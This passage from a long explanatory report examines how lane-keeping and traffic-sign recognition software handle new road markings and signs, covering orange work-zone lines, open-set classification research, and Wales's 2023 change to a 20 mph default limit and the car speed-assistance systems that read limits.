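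The National Committee on Uniform Traffic Control Devices recommends changes to the manual. In April its chair reported that a proposal for an interim approval of orange markings had drawn a significant amount of comment (Boudreau, 2026, *Chair's Message*). The committee had never handled such a request and had no procedure for it. Boudreau announced in August that the committee's council had nevertheless approved two items on orange markings in June, one for an interim approval and one for the manual's rules on work zones. FHWA still has to decide. It is preparing a revision of the manual with more substantive changes, which will need public comment.

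Existing trials left some of FHWA's questions unanswered, according to Caltrans' *Evaluation of Orange Pavement Markings for Work Zones* (2026). With FHWA's approval, California will test orange markings at up to six more sites in 2027, at a cost of about $600,000. The researchers will measure how well the colour and reflectivity last, study how drivers keep to their lanes, and draft a request for interim approval. They expect the work to take two years, so a decision before 2028 looks unlikely unless FHWA acts on the committee's vote first.

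In the new tests, orange will supplement the white and yellow lines instead of replacing them. Cameras and drivers who have never seen an orange line will still have a familiar one to follow.

### How a camera finds a line

A lane-keeping system warns the driver or steers the car back when the car is about to drift across a line. It has to find that line in camera images dozens of times a second. A typical program detects edges, where brightness changes sharply, since paint is usually lighter than pavement. It keeps pairs of edges about a painted line's width apart, joins them into long strips, and works out where the lane runs.

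Contrast matters most for detecting a lane line. Williamson and Lin cite Swedish research which found that, by the measure it used, a line must score at least 85 millicandelas and at least 5 more than the road around it. By day, the camera's ability to find the line depends on how bright the paint is relative to the pavement. At night the line must also reflect the headlights, so a marking that is easy to detect at noon may be hard to detect at midnight if its beads are worn. FHWA gave agencies until 6 September 2026 to implement a method for keeping their lane lines reflective enough.

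In one set of tests that Williamson and Lin review, cameras also detected 6-inch lines better than 4-inch lines, both by day and by night. Michigan decided to change all its high-speed roads to 6-inch lines starting in 2020. On 70 mph roads, cameras detected lines best at 25 to 55 feet. A car at that speed covers 55 feet in just over half a second, which leaves little time to correct a mistake where lanes shift.

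Colour is less important than a driver might think. Some systems use it to distinguish yellow lines from white, but others work in shades of grey, which is cheaper. A common formula for converting a colour to grey is

grey = 0.299 R + 0.587 G + 0.114 B,

where R, G and B are the amounts of red, green and blue, each from 0 to 255. White comes out at 255. A strong orange with R = 255, G = 140 and B = 0 comes out at about 158. On dark asphalt with a grey value of 80, both lines stand out clearly. On pale concrete with a value of 170, the orange line is slightly darker than the road and nearly vanishes, although a person would see it at once. (The values for the paint and the pavement are invented, and real cameras and lighting vary.)

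The California patterns reduce this risk because they keep the white dash. An orange border could still help or hurt detection, depending on the pavement. When researchers in Texas tested white lines with black borders, which should increase contrast, cameras detected them better in one direction of travel and worse in the other.

### The Indiana test of lane-keeping cars

Williamson and Lin also drove cars with lane-departure warnings and lane keeping along freeways at 55 to 70 mph. They call the cars autonomous, but these features only assist a driver. They tested each type of marking at least 50 times but do not give the number or models of the cars.

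The cars detected solid and dashed orange lines every time, as they did white and yellow ones. Fifty successes out of 50 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 6%, by the same calculation as for the spoken warnings in Martens's simulator. The uncertainty is larger if most of the passes came from a few cars on the same stretch of line. The result makes it unlikely that such systems generally miss orange lines, but it is weak evidence about any particular model or about faded orange on concrete.

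A 100% detection rate can include late detections. Where white dashes were worn, some cars crossed the line by 6 to 12 inches before the alert came. In a work zone with a barrier two feet from the line, that is a quarter to half of the space. If cars reported these late alerts, an agency could use them to find where its lines are wearing out.

No car in the test reacted to a ghost line, which is correct because ghost lines should be ignored. But nearly all of them ran down the middle of a lane or crossed it diagonally, where software does not expect a lane boundary. Williamson and Lin note that a ghost line close to the new line and parallel with it might have a different effect. Drivers are also most likely to confuse the two lines when they are close and parallel.

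### Choosing between two lines

Suppose a crew shifts a 12-foot lane 4 feet to the right, marks it with orange lines, and leaves the old white lines in place. Both pairs of lines are 12 feet apart, so software that checks whether two lines are a plausible distance apart will accept both. If it then selects the pair with more contrast, it may well choose the white pair and steer the car along the old lane, even though it detected every line correctly.

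To choose correctly, the program needs a rule that the temporary colour overrides the permanent one. A program that works in grey cannot apply this rule because it has discarded the colour. A program that uses colour needs the right rule for the place. A rule that orange overrides white would be correct in Auckland, but in California, where orange supplements white, it would make the car disregard a white line that still applies.

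The Indiana researchers tested whether cars reacted to orange lines, but not whether they followed them instead of conflicting white ones. A closed-track trial could test this fairly easily by leaving both pairs of lines intact and recording which pair each car follows. It would also need to include cones, because they can override any line and because Waymo's robotaxis entered closed freeway lanes in 2026.

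The MUTCD now has a part on automated vehicles, but it may help more with detection than with this choice. California's version, Caltrans' *Provisions for Traffic Control Devices* (2026), says that the location, condition, design and consistent use of signs affect how well driving systems can read them. It also requires any machine-readable pattern on a sign to be invisible to people, so the puzzling black-and-white shapes beside the German motorway would not be allowed on an American sign. In June 2026 the national committee's council approved an item on research recommendations for this part of the manual.

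Software can learn what a line means more easily when the same marking has the same meaning everywhere. Testing a new marking temporarily reduces this uniformity. During the orange trials, orange tape replaced white lines at Sellersburg. Interstate 5 had orange stripes ahead of the white dashes in one direction and on both sides of the dashes in the other.

### Twenty miles of spilled paint

In 2023, a stripe of spilled yellow paint more than 20 miles long on Interstate 95 in Florida triggered cars' lane-keeping systems.

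Software could easily mistake a stripe of leaked yellow paint for a lane line. Fresh yellow paint contrasts strongly with asphalt, and paint that leaks from a moving vehicle runs in the direction of travel, like a real line. The ghost lines that cars ignored in Indiana, by contrast, were faint, and many lay at an angle. Checking the stripe's colour might not help, since yellow is a normal colour for lines on American roads.

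A driver can also recognise a spill by its wandering path, its ragged edges and the other cars driving over it without hesitation. Her car may still mistake it for a lane line, and warn her or pull at the wheel while she correctly follows the real lines. Driving 20 miles alongside the spill at 70 mph would take about 17 minutes, long enough for her to switch the system off or learn to ignore its warnings, including a correct one later in the trip.

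FHWA's procedure for approving experiments does not protect against stripes of spilled paint, because spills are accidental. Grinding off a stripe may also leave a ghost line just as long.

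## Traffic-sign recognition software meeting a sign it was not trained on

Most traffic-sign recognition software works in two stages. A detector searches the whole camera image and draws a box around anything that looks like a sign. A classifier then labels the part of the image inside each box as one of perhaps several hundred signs, such as a yield sign.

A new sign can cause an error at either stage. Suppose an agency puts up the first coral sign in the United States. The detector may treat it as part of the background, in which case the classifier never receives it and the car continues as if there were no sign. If the detector does find the sign, a closed-set classifier will give it the label of a different sign, and the car may follow that sign's instruction.

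### Finding signs in unfamiliar countries

A detector does not need to know what a sign means, so one might expect it to handle new ones well. Most signs, whatever is printed on them, are flat panels at a standard height with a coating that strongly reflects laser light. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector from the chipmaker Qualcomm that uses this idea and combines camera images with lidar.

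A detector trained on recordings from 14 European countries reached an average precision of 0.55 on that collection. This score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects missed signs, false detections and how closely the box drawn around each sign fits it. On Qualcomm's recordings, from more than 60 countries, the same detector scored 0.38. Both collections used the same sensors, so the cameras do not explain the drop. Training on Qualcomm's recordings raised the score to 0.65, so the signs were not simply too hard to find.

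Part of the lost score came from badly fitting bounding boxes. When the researchers accepted looser boxes, the score fell from 0.78 to 0.63, a drop of about a fifth instead of nearly a third. Lidar did not make the detector independent of the country, since the version that scored 0.38 already used it. The drop was proportionally larger for signs that looked small in the image (0.44 to 0.27) than for large ones (0.86 to 0.71). A sign 200 metres away may cover only 10 by 10 pixels.

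### How a classifier can be wrong and confident

A classifier gives each label on its list a score, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. For n labels with scores s₁ to sₙ, the confidence in label i is

pᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

Suppose a program knows only stop, yield and no-entry signs, and it gives a new red sign scores of 4, 1 and 0.5, respectively. The exponentials of these scores are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, which add up to 59.0. The program's confidence in "stop" is therefore 54.6 / 59.0, or 92.6%.

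The 92.6% only means that "stop" fits much better than "yield" or "no entry". All three may fit badly, but softmax cannot show this because it depends only on the differences between the scores. If every score were 5 points higher (9, 6 and 5.5), the confidence in "stop" would still be 92.6%.

The energy score keeps the information that softmax discards. Weitang Liu and colleagues proposed it in 2020 as a way of detecting unfamiliar inputs. It is minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials:

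E = −ln(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₙ)).

For the new sign, E is −ln(59.0), or −4.08. A real stop sign with scores of 9, 1 and 0.5 has an energy of −9.00, because its highest score is much higher. A program that treats any sign with an energy above −6 as unknown would accept the stop sign and reject the new one, although softmax gives both a top probability of over 90%.

These numbers are invented to show the difference clearly, and the scores of real signs overlap. A faded stop sign might get 4, 0.5 and 0, which gives an energy of −4.05, so the program would reject it along with the new sign. A new sign that closely resembles a stop sign might get a 9 and be accepted. Wherever the developer sets the limit, the program will reject some familiar signs or accept some new ones, and usually both.

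### A 41-class system on Indian roads

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Mishra, Tailor and Lone (2026) tested a sign-recognition system on a cheap ($399) computer of the kind a car might carry. The system uses a detector that looks for signs of any type and a classifier with 41 classes, trained on pictures of Indian signs at night. They ran it on four videos and checked its output against hand-made labels. One video showed signs from outside the 41 classes, as well as signs from within those classes that had unusual shapes, materials or lettering.

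| Video | Finding signs (mean average precision) | Signs found and labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Dense city traffic | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Rain | 61.2% | 68.6% |
| Dark rural roads | 56.6% | 62.1% |
| Unlisted and odd-looking signs | 59.4% | 37.1% |

The most useful comparison is between the last two rows. The detector did slightly better on the unfamiliar signs than on the dark rural roads, where signs were about as small in the image. Yet the whole system correctly labelled far fewer of the unfamiliar signs, so most of the extra errors must come from the classifier.

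The 37.1% accuracy combines two problems that need different remedies, signs missing from the system's list and listed signs that look odd. If half of the signs were unlisted and the system got all of them wrong, it must have read 74% of the listed signs correctly, about the same as in dense traffic. It would then mainly need a way to flag signs that are not on its list. If only a tenth were unlisted, and it again got all of them wrong, it read 41% of the listed signs correctly, and its developers should start by training it on more pictures of odd-looking signs. Mishra and colleagues discuss the two problems separately but tested them together.

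The gap between the videos may also overstate the effect of unfamiliar signs. The training pictures came from the same recordings as the other three videos, but the researchers recorded the unfamiliar signs separately, so some of the errors could come from new streets and backgrounds. The video of unfamiliar signs has 2,181 labelled images but fewer distinct signs, because each sign appears in many frames. If every sign stayed in view for two seconds at 30 frames a second, the video would contain only about 36 signs.

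The system has an "unknown" label, but it helps only sometimes. In one frame, the system gave this label, with 91% confidence, to a direction board of a type missing from its training pictures. It labelled two other unfamiliar boards "direction", with only 50% and 52% confidence. The most worrying example is a decorative blue board with text, which it labelled "direction" with 89% confidence. Mishra and colleagues describe confident mislabelling of unknown signs as the main type of failure, but this board was not a traffic sign. Their published examples therefore show that the system can be wrong with high confidence, but not how often this happens with new signs.

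A feature that makes the system more reliable on familiar signs could make such errors last longer. Blur or glare can make a label flicker from frame to frame, so the system stores its last five readings of each sign. If at least three agree, with an average confidence above 60%, it locks that label. It then ignores any "unknown" reading and replaces the locked label only with another sign label whose average confidence is more than 5 percentage points higher.

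Locking raised the share of correct labels in dense traffic from 65% to 75%. But if the system reads a distant new sign as "no entry" three times with 65% confidence, it will keep reporting "no entry" until the car has passed, even if it reads the sign as "unknown" with 90% confidence at closer range. Drivers in Martens's experiments had a similar difficulty when they expected a familiar sign and did not take in its replacement, although their expectation came from years on the same road rather than a few blurred frames.

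In the same study, three earlier recognition systems lost between 20 and 30 percentage points of average precision when they processed whole videos instead of pictures selected from the same recordings. The selected pictures did not include frames with severe glare or blur, but a car has to process such frames too.

### A million pictures of signs

Developers usually compare sign-reading programs on public datasets, most of which cover one country and a limited number of signs. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) combined many of these datasets with pictures from the internet into TS-1M, which has 454 sign categories.

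| Dataset | Signs from | Categories | Pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | Germany | 43 | 51,839 |
| LISA | United States | 47 | 7,855 |
| TT100K | China | 127 | 30,000 |
| ARTS | United States | 175 | 36,187 |
| MTSD | Worldwide | 313 | 206,388 |
| TS-1M | Worldwide | 454 | 1,267,558 |

The TS-1M total includes altered copies, such as rotated or blurred versions, which enlarged the collection by about 30%. Roughly 975,000 of the images are originals. Much of the work was deciding which labels from different countries meant the same thing. The team merged signs with equivalent meanings but kept signs separate if they differed in number, direction or vehicle type.

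Zhao and colleagues tested 19 programs on cropped pictures of signs, so the results show how well the programs classify signs but not how well they detect them. The baseline was ResNet50, a conventional image classifier. CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pictures paired with text and released in 2021, had the best overall accuracy.

| Test | ResNet50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| All 454 categories | 92.6% | 95.3% |
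| Rare categories (fewer than 40 test pictures) | 83.8% | 92.9% |
| Pictures smaller than 30 by 30 pixels | 87.7% | 93.1% |
| Ten datasets kept out of training, on average | 89.0% | 93.5% |
| Polish signs, with Poland kept out of training | 84.6% | 97.2% |

In these tests, CLIP's lead is largest on the Polish signs (12.6 percentage points) and the rare categories (9.1 points), though it averages only 4.5 points across the ten datasets kept out of training. A rare sign is much easier to recognize than a new one. The collection has about 4.4 training pictures for every test picture, so a category with 39 test pictures has about 170 training pictures, while a road agency's new sign has none.

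The tests on other countries more closely resemble a car crossing a border. For each country, the team removed that country's dataset and any pictures from the same region in the other sources, then retrained every program. All 19 programs averaged over 87%.

However, those high scores also show that few of the foreign signs were of a new type, because a conventional classifier almost never chooses a category for which it had no training pictures. ResNet50 scored 92.6% on Chinese signs after training without pictures from China, so at most about 7% of those test pictures can have belonged to categories that were new to it. The rest must have been types of sign that other countries also use, perhaps with a different typeface or shade of red. The tests therefore mainly measure how well classifiers handle changes in a sign's appearance.

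CLIP may also have had an advantage that the experiment could not remove, because it had learned from a huge collection of internet pictures before Zhao and colleagues trained it on signs. Some of those pictures probably showed Polish or Turkish roads. The researchers acknowledge that this earlier training, as well as CLIP's use of text, could explain its lead. CLIP did not lead on German signs, where it scored 94.3%, slightly below ResNet50's 94.9%.

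Every test picture belonged to one of the 454 categories, so the benchmark did not measure whether a program could flag a sign that belonged to none of them. A program could get the highest score and still assign every new sign to one of those categories.

The team also drove a test vehicle along 1.4 km of university roads. CLIP labelled the signs, a second model (LLaVA) wrote out each sign's rule, and lidar supplied its position. The resulting map had 34 signs, each linked to a category and a sentence about what drivers must do. This shows how a prior map could store the meaning of signs as well as their location. But a map built this way would also store the software's mistakes, and a car using it later might give the stored sentence more weight than its own uncertain reading of the sign.

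### Recognising that an object is unknown

The most direct remedy is for the software to flag any sign it cannot identify. *Towards Open World Detection* (Bulzan and Cernăzanu-Glăvan, 2025) describes the general problem, called out-of-distribution detection, as recognising data from beyond a system's training experience. Open-set recognition also requires the software to classify the signs it was trained on.

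Recognizing that a sign is unfamiliar is harder for a detector than for a classifier. A classifier receives an already cropped image and only has to determine whether it fits a known class. A detector also has to distinguish unknown objects from sky, walls and trees, which is difficult because it is trained to treat any unlabelled object as background.

Zhang, Lu and Betz (2026), in *Beyond Known Objects*, suspected that ordinary detectors nevertheless pick up some general sense of what an object looks like. Their method, NAN-SPOT, takes an existing detector and looks at the list of numbers with which it represents each candidate box internally. It then calculates

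NAN = (sum of the sizes of all the numbers) / (how many of them are above zero).

The invented lists (3, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1) both add up to 6, but the first has a NAN of 3 and the second a NAN of 1. A high NAN suggests that the box contains an object, even if the detector has no label for it.

The measure is unreliable by itself because it is also high for tiny fragments and for boxes along the edge of the picture. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a small additional program to combine it with the detector's confidence and the size and position of the box. If the detector's confidence in a label is high, the system uses that label. If it isn't, but the additional program classifies the box as containing an object, the system reports an unknown object. It ignores all other boxes.

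The additional program needed about 400 pictures and roughly a minute to train, whereas earlier systems took between 140 and 476 hours. On a set of 890 everyday photographs with 1,853 unknown objects, NAN-SPOT found 39.2% of the objects, slightly more than the best earlier system (37.6%). The 39.2% is an average over several standards for how tightly a box must fit around an object, so the system probably found the rough location of more objects than that, though it still missed many.

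NAN itself contributed less than the name NAN-SPOT suggests, since the system still found 37.4% of unknown objects without it. NAN-SPOT improved more clearly at avoiding wrong labels, giving unknown objects a familiar label 308 times, compared with 881 times for the best earlier system. For a car, avoiding wrong labels may matter more than the small gain in finding objects, because a wrong label can lead to a wrong manoeuvre.

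Zhang and colleagues did not test traffic signs, and in their photographs an "unknown" object could be almost anything. In driving pictures, NAN-SPOT marked road barriers as unknown objects. A car could use that label to avoid hitting them, but not to determine whether they convey a rule. A detector like the one Mishra and colleagues used has an advantage because it is designed to find only signs, whatever their type. If a classifier could reliably reject bad matches, it could label what the detector found as an "unknown sign", which is more useful than "unknown object".

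A car whose software reports an unknown sign can slow down, ask for remote assistance or save the picture for its developers. How cautious it can reasonably be depends partly on how often the software raises false alarms, since even rare ones add up across many vehicles. Zhang and colleagues set their confidence threshold by giving equal weight to accuracy on known objects and to finding unknown ones. A developer of sign-reading software would have to decide whether missing a new sign is as bad as doubting a familiar one, and the answer is probably different for a parking sign and a stop sign.

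### Backing off to "warning sign"

Software that labels an unfamiliar sign only as "unknown" discards information that a driver would use. A visitor who doesn't recognize the animal on a yellow diamond can still tell that the sign is a warning. Software can similarly assign the sign to a broader category if its labels form a hierarchy, with "deer", "cattle" and "horse rider" under "animal warning", and "animal warning" under "warning sign".

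To decide how specific to be, the program adds up the probabilities of all the labels under a general class. Suppose it gives a new sign 40% for deer, 33% for cattle and 23% for horse rider, with 4% for everything else. No single label is convincing, but "animal warning" gets 96%. (These numbers are invented.)

Wallin, Kahl and Hammarstrand (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hierarchical Open-Set Classification*, used this sum to train software on unlabelled pictures. The software labels a picture itself when a sum exceeds 95%, then learns from that label. They tested it on species and everyday objects, leaving some categories out of the labelled pictures. For a picture from one of the omitted categories, the correct answer was the nearest general class.

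Wallin and colleagues measured errors in steps up or down the hierarchy. With 20 labelled pictures per category, the answers for unlabelled species were on average 0.69 steps from the correct class, compared with 0.81 for a program that learned only from the labelled pictures. For everyday objects, the figures were 1.64 and 1.73. An error of one and a half steps could mean answering "sign" instead of "animal warning", which would be of little use to a car.

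The program also became overconfident as training continued. Its early labels for unlabelled categories were mostly correct and general, but its later ones were more specific and wrong. Wallin and colleagues reduced this problem by not adding labels to a class after the first wave. A company that retrains its sign-reading software on the software's own predictions could similarly train it to identify a new sign as an old one.

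Their result may not fully apply to a sign on its first day, because the program's unlabelled pictures included examples of the categories missing from the labelled ones. A car company would have such pictures of a new sign only after its vehicles had passed it a number of times.

The method also requires a hierarchy that matches what a camera can see. Traffic signs suit this better than most objects because agencies deliberately give related signs the same shape and colour. A 2022 study by Idoia Ruiz and Joan Serrat applied an earlier version of the idea to traffic signs. But the hierarchy differs between countries. American warning signs are usually yellow diamonds, while those in much of Europe are triangles with red borders.

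Knowing a sign's general class is most useful for warnings, because slowing down and looking is a sensible response to nearly all of them. It helps less with prohibitions. If the software identifies a round sign with a red border only as a prohibition, it cannot determine whether the sign bans entry, overtaking or driving above a certain speed. Stopping in the road until the sign is identified could be more dangerous than breaking any of these rules.

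### Matching a sign to a description

With a model like CLIP, a developer can in principle add a new sign by writing one more line of text, without collecting pictures of the sign. One part of the model turns a picture into a list of numbers, another part does the same with text, and training makes the lists similar when the picture and text belong together. To classify a sign, the program compares the list for its picture with the list for each category's text and chooses the closest.

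Zhao and colleagues tested models without first training them on the study's signs. Given only the names of the 454 categories, CLIP chose the right one 6.6% of the time. Adding descriptions of the scene and the rule raised this to 9.7%. Two later models, BLIP and LLaVA, reached about 17% with the same descriptions. All three did far better than random guessing, which would be right 0.2% of the time, but none was accurate enough for a car to rely on.

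Training on signs raised CLIP's accuracy to 95.5% when it was given category names. With longer descriptions, accuracy fell to 67.4%, even though the descriptions contained more information. The drop disappeared when training also included the descriptions. Such a model evidently comes to depend on the style of text used in training, which could be a problem if someone else later writes the description of a new sign.

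This experiment changed the text for all the categories at once, so adding a single category with text in the usual style might cause less trouble. Researchers could test this by training a model on 400 of the categories and then adding the other 54 by description alone.

*Contrastive Learning-Driven Traffic Sign Perception* (Lu, Xiu and colleagues, 2025) uses text descriptions of what a camera can see, giving the shape, colour and symbol of each of 221 Chinese signs. One description is "a circular blue sign with a white arrow indicating straight ahead". This seems more promising than describing a sign's rule, because a model cannot infer from a sign's shape that drivers must give way. A new sign is also likely to combine elements that the model has already seen, such as a blue circle and an arrow.

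They combined these texts with an open-vocabulary detector, which can search for objects that match a written description. For categories with fewer than ten examples, eight of the 21 published scores were 100 and three were 0. An older detector scored 99.5 on one of the categories where the new system scored 0. Such extremes are expected when a category has only one or two test pictures, so they are weak evidence of how well either system works.

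The other figures also need caution because the paper is an unfinished draft and its tables conflict. One table gives 88.9% as the share of signs found, while another gives the same number as average precision. These results do not yet show how well Lu and colleagues' idea works. Even most of the rare categories had a few training pictures, so the experiment was not mainly a test of completely new signs.

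An open vocabulary also does not make a program open-set, meaning able to recognize that a sign is unknown. CLIP always matches an image to the closest text on its list, so if nobody has added a description of the new sign, it will choose an old sign's description. It may do so with high confidence, because softmax scores each description only relative to the others on the list. Descriptions make up for missing pictures, but somebody still has to know that the new sign exists in order to describe it.

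### Reading the words on a sign

Some models, such as LLaVA, combine an image model with a language model, so they can describe a sign in a sentence instead of only matching it to a list. A model that can read the words "ROAD CLOSED AHEAD" on a sign may not need a category for that sign. The language model's training text may also include the highway codes of many countries, so it could identify a foreign sign that no driving dataset contains.

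LLaVA reached 97.0% on TS-1M after training with full descriptions, the best result in that set of experiments. This shows that the model is good at naming the 454 known signs, but Zhao and colleagues say the result does not directly test whether it understands traffic rules. The low scores before training should not count heavily against such models today, because the version of LLaVA they used dates from 2023 and much more capable models have appeared since.

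Speed has been another obstacle. On a powerful desktop graphics card, LLaVA processed 8 pictures a second, while ResNet50 processed 434. A car could use a fast classifier for most signs and send only the uncertain cases to a slower model, but this works only if the classifier reports low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. A confident error like the one in the three-class example would never reach the slower model.

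The camera also has to be close enough to read the sign. A sign that is 10 pixels wide at 200 metres is 100 pixels wide at 20 metres. If its longest line has ten letters and the model needs ten pixels for each, the model can read the sign only from within 20 metres, which a car at 45 mph covers in about one second. Larger signs and sharper cameras allow more time, and drivers have the same problem with small signs. Shape and colour are visible from much farther away, so a car would do well to start slowing for an unfamiliar sign before it can read the words.

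Many signs, especially in Europe, have no words. If an agency invents a symbol after a model's training ends, the training data cannot include an explanation of it, so the model has to infer the meaning from the drawing, as a driver would. It may do this well when the symbol resembles what it stands for, but even American drivers misunderstand some of the MUTCD's symbols.

The words on a sign can be unclear. A model could read every letter of the recommended sign for hybrid beacons and, like a driver, still fail to stop again on flashing red. It would also have to work out whether the sign applies to its lane and whether an agency put it there. Text on an advertisement, or on a sign made to deceive the car, can mislead models that act on written words.

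## Speed limits changed across a country: Wales in 2023 and cars that read limits

On most built-up roads in Britain, no sign displays the speed limit, so even perfect sign-reading software can't read it. On 17 September 2023, Wales lowered this unsigned limit from 30 mph to 20 mph. About 7,500 miles of road got a new limit, much of it on streets that looked exactly as they had the day before.

### A limit marked by lampposts

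British law calls these streets restricted roads. They are mostly in residential areas and have lampposts about every 200 yards (Reeves, 2023, *Drivers issued urgent sat nav warning*). A driver entering a town usually passes a sign showing the limit, but after that has to infer it from the street lights and the absence of repeaters, the small signs that remind drivers of a limit other than the default.

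A lit street without repeater signs therefore meant 30 mph in Wales until September 2023 and has meant 20 since. An identical street in England still means 30, so drivers and software have to know which country they are in, as with Germany's yellow lines. The commuter who missed a new yield sign could have seen it by looking carefully, but a street without repeaters has no sign along it showing the new limit.

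### Old signs, late maps and exceptions

Some councils removed old speed markings too early, and others left old signs up too long. In July, Clark (2023) reported in *Councils not ready with 20mph maps as change to default limit nears* that crews in the Cynon Valley had already removed the painted limits, more than two months before the limit changed. After the change, Clyne Farm's *A default 20mph speed limit for Wales*, a local business's advice to visitors, warned that 30 mph signs were still up on some roads where the limit was now 20. A driver who followed those signs and drove at 30 would have been speeding. Clyne Farm told drivers who were unsure to go by the street lights.

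Councils could also keep some roads at 30 mph, and these need repeater signs because drivers would otherwise assume 20. Just before the change, BBC's *20mph* put the exceptions at about 3% of 30 mph roads. The share by length seems to have been higher, as Nation.Cymru's *Casualties on Wales’ 20mph and 30mph roads fall by 35%* (2026) reports that the length of 30 mph roads fell from about 13,100 km to 980 km, or 7.5% of the original.

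The list of exceptions has kept growing. The Welsh Government invited complaints about particular roads in 2024, and Cardiff alone received 933 requests to restore 30 mph. Molloy, in *Four major roads to revert to 30mph after review*, reports that this led to new signs on parts of four main roads in August 2026. One of the four, Newport Road, stays at 20 mph beside a school, so drivers there now meet several limits on a road that used to have one. Wrexham restored 30 mph on 52 stretches of road in 2025. Groves (2026), in *Senedd Members reject Reform bid to scrap 20mph speed limits*, reports that the Welsh parliament voted 51 to 37 to keep the 20 mph default.

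### Drivers who didn't know and drivers who didn't slow down

Transport for Wales, a government-owned company, began measuring speeds at 43 sites before the default limit changed to 20 mph. In the winter of 2024–25, 54% of vehicles were travelling at 24 mph or less, according to ETSC's *Wales' first full year of 20 mph default limits* (2025). That share was higher than before the change, but nearly half of drivers were still going more than 4 mph over the limit more than a year later.

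Roadside sensors record a car's speed, not what its driver believes the limit is, and average speeds don't show this either. *Wales 20mph* (2025), a briefing by 20's Plenty for Us, a group that campaigns for 20 mph limits, cites an overall fall of 2.4 mph. The average would fall by that much if every driver slowed by 2.4 mph, or if a quarter of drivers slowed by nearly 10 mph and the rest did not slow down.

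The trend over time is a better clue. Clark (2026), in *Declining compliance with 20mph limits in Wales*, reported in February that compliance had worsened again. If drivers were speeding because they hadn't heard of the new limit or had forgotten it, compliance should have improved after months of publicity, reminders and fines. A government task force had predicted in 2020 that speeds would keep falling as people got used to the limit, according to Welsh Government's *Written statement 20mph early speed data*. People rarely become less aware of a rule during a national argument about it, so it seems more likely that many drivers know the limit and have stopped trying to keep to it, or never tried. Before the change, drivers usually had signs to remind them of 20 mph limits, yet the motoring organisation RAC was already calling compliance with those limits "quite poor", as The Independent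 reported.

Some drivers may exceed the limit unknowingly. A driver may know that the default is 20 and still be wrong about the street she is on, especially if it used to be an exception or has just become one. The full spread of speeds could help to separate these drivers from those who speed knowingly. Drivers who think the limit is 30 should still cluster just under 30, while those who know it is 20 and resent it might settle at about 25.

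Speeding offences in north Wales rose 55%, from 62,742 in 2023 to 97,088 in 2024, according to a price-comparison firm's analysis in Nation.Cymru's *Drivers ‘risk fines’ as old sat navs miss Wales’ 20mph zones* (2025). Some of that increase must come from the end of a grace period, because police mostly advised drivers instead of fining them in the first months of the 20mph limit.

### Fewer collisions

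Injuries have fallen even though many drivers ignore the limit. Senedd Research's *What impact has 20mph had on road safety in Wales?* (2026) compares the year to June 2023 with 2024. It counts 20 and 30 mph roads together because most 30 mph roads became 20 mph roads, and that change alone would reduce the number of collisions on 30 mph roads.

| Change in injury collisions | 20 and 30 mph roads | Other roads |
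|---|---|---|
| Wales | −22.5% | −0.2% |
| England | −4.7% | −1.3% |
| Scotland | +1.5% | −7.4% |

This is fairly strong evidence that the lower limit helped. Wales changed the limit on nearly all its streets on one day, so the fall can't be due to officials choosing streets that had just happened to have unusually many crashes, which was a problem with the evidence on Tucson's crossing beacons. There was no similar fall on other Welsh roads or on streets in England and Scotland.

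The most recent official figures show a larger fall but are weaker evidence of the limit's effect. In April to June 2026, police recorded 299 collisions on 20 and 30 mph roads, 37% fewer than the 477 in the same months of 2023. The totals for all Welsh roads imply that collisions on the other roads also fell, by about 15%. In the Welsh Government's *Road collisions and casualties continue to fall*, the transport minister also welcomed a 22% drop since the previous spring. The default limit was 20 mph in both springs and compliance was getting worse, so something else probably caused most of that drop, such as the weather, less traffic or chance.

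Transport for Wales says it needs at least three years of collision data to judge the policy properly. The independent evaluators were due to begin their second stage in October 2026, according to Welsh Government (2026), and will deliver a final report in 2029.

### How long the maps took

Satellite navigators could show drivers the wrong limit for months. Google told the BBC that its teams were following the change. Garmin said it updates the street maps in its car devices up to twice a year, so a driver who installed every update promptly could still wait six months for the new limits. The RAC sensibly advised people to trust the signs instead, but this was of limited use on streets without signs.

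In a discussion called *Wales change from 30mph to 20mph speed limits*, volunteers who edit the map of the navigation app Waze divided the country among themselves by area to update the limits. They couldn't replace every 30 with a 20, so they used the government's online list of exceptions, which many councils had been slow to fill in. Volunteers also changed many limits in OpenStreetMap, a free map that anyone can edit, but in *[UK] Updating Wales Speed Limit changes for maxspeed*, a thread from long after the change, a user points out that Quarella Road in Bridgend was still listed as 30.

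Maps built into cars were the slowest to change. In May 2025, 20 months after the limit changed, many factory-fitted systems still had the old limits because they read their maps from memory cards or ran software that did not update itself. These errors last until the owner updates the system, and owners who trust the display have no particular reason to update it.

### How a car works out the limit

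The European Union requires new cars to have Intelligent Speed Assistance (ISA), which displays the speed limit and either warns a driver who exceeds it or limits the car's speed. The requirement began with new models in July 2022 and has covered every new car since July 2024. Drivers can override ISA or switch it off, but it comes back on each time they start the car.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021) sets the requirements for intelligent speed assistance systems. Manufacturers may use a camera, a map or both, and the regulation describes a camera combined with satellite positioning and a digital map as the most reliable option. It doesn't specify which source the car should use when the camera and map give different limits.

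The regulation lists signs for each member state, with the speed the car should display for each. Explicit signs show the speed as a number, but for implicit signs the car has to infer it from the sign's meaning. For example, the start of a motorway means 120 km/h in Belgium and 140 km/h in Bulgaria. The sign at the edge of a Belgian town means 50 km/h, although a car that can detect its region may display 30 where that is the limit. The regulation does not require cars to read limits painted on the road.

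In much of Europe, a camera can recognise the default limit from the town-name sign. In Wales it would have to recognise street lights, estimate how far apart they are and check that there are no repeater signs. Getting the limit from a map is much easier, as long as the map is up to date.

### What the approval test leaves out

Each system has to pass two kinds of test before a manufacturer can sell it. In the first, testers put up at least three speed-limit signs that are missing from the car's map, and the car must display each limit within two seconds of passing the sign. The signs must be undamaged and in plain view for at least a second. This is a good test of whether the car detects a familiar sign in a new place, such as a temporary limit at roadworks.

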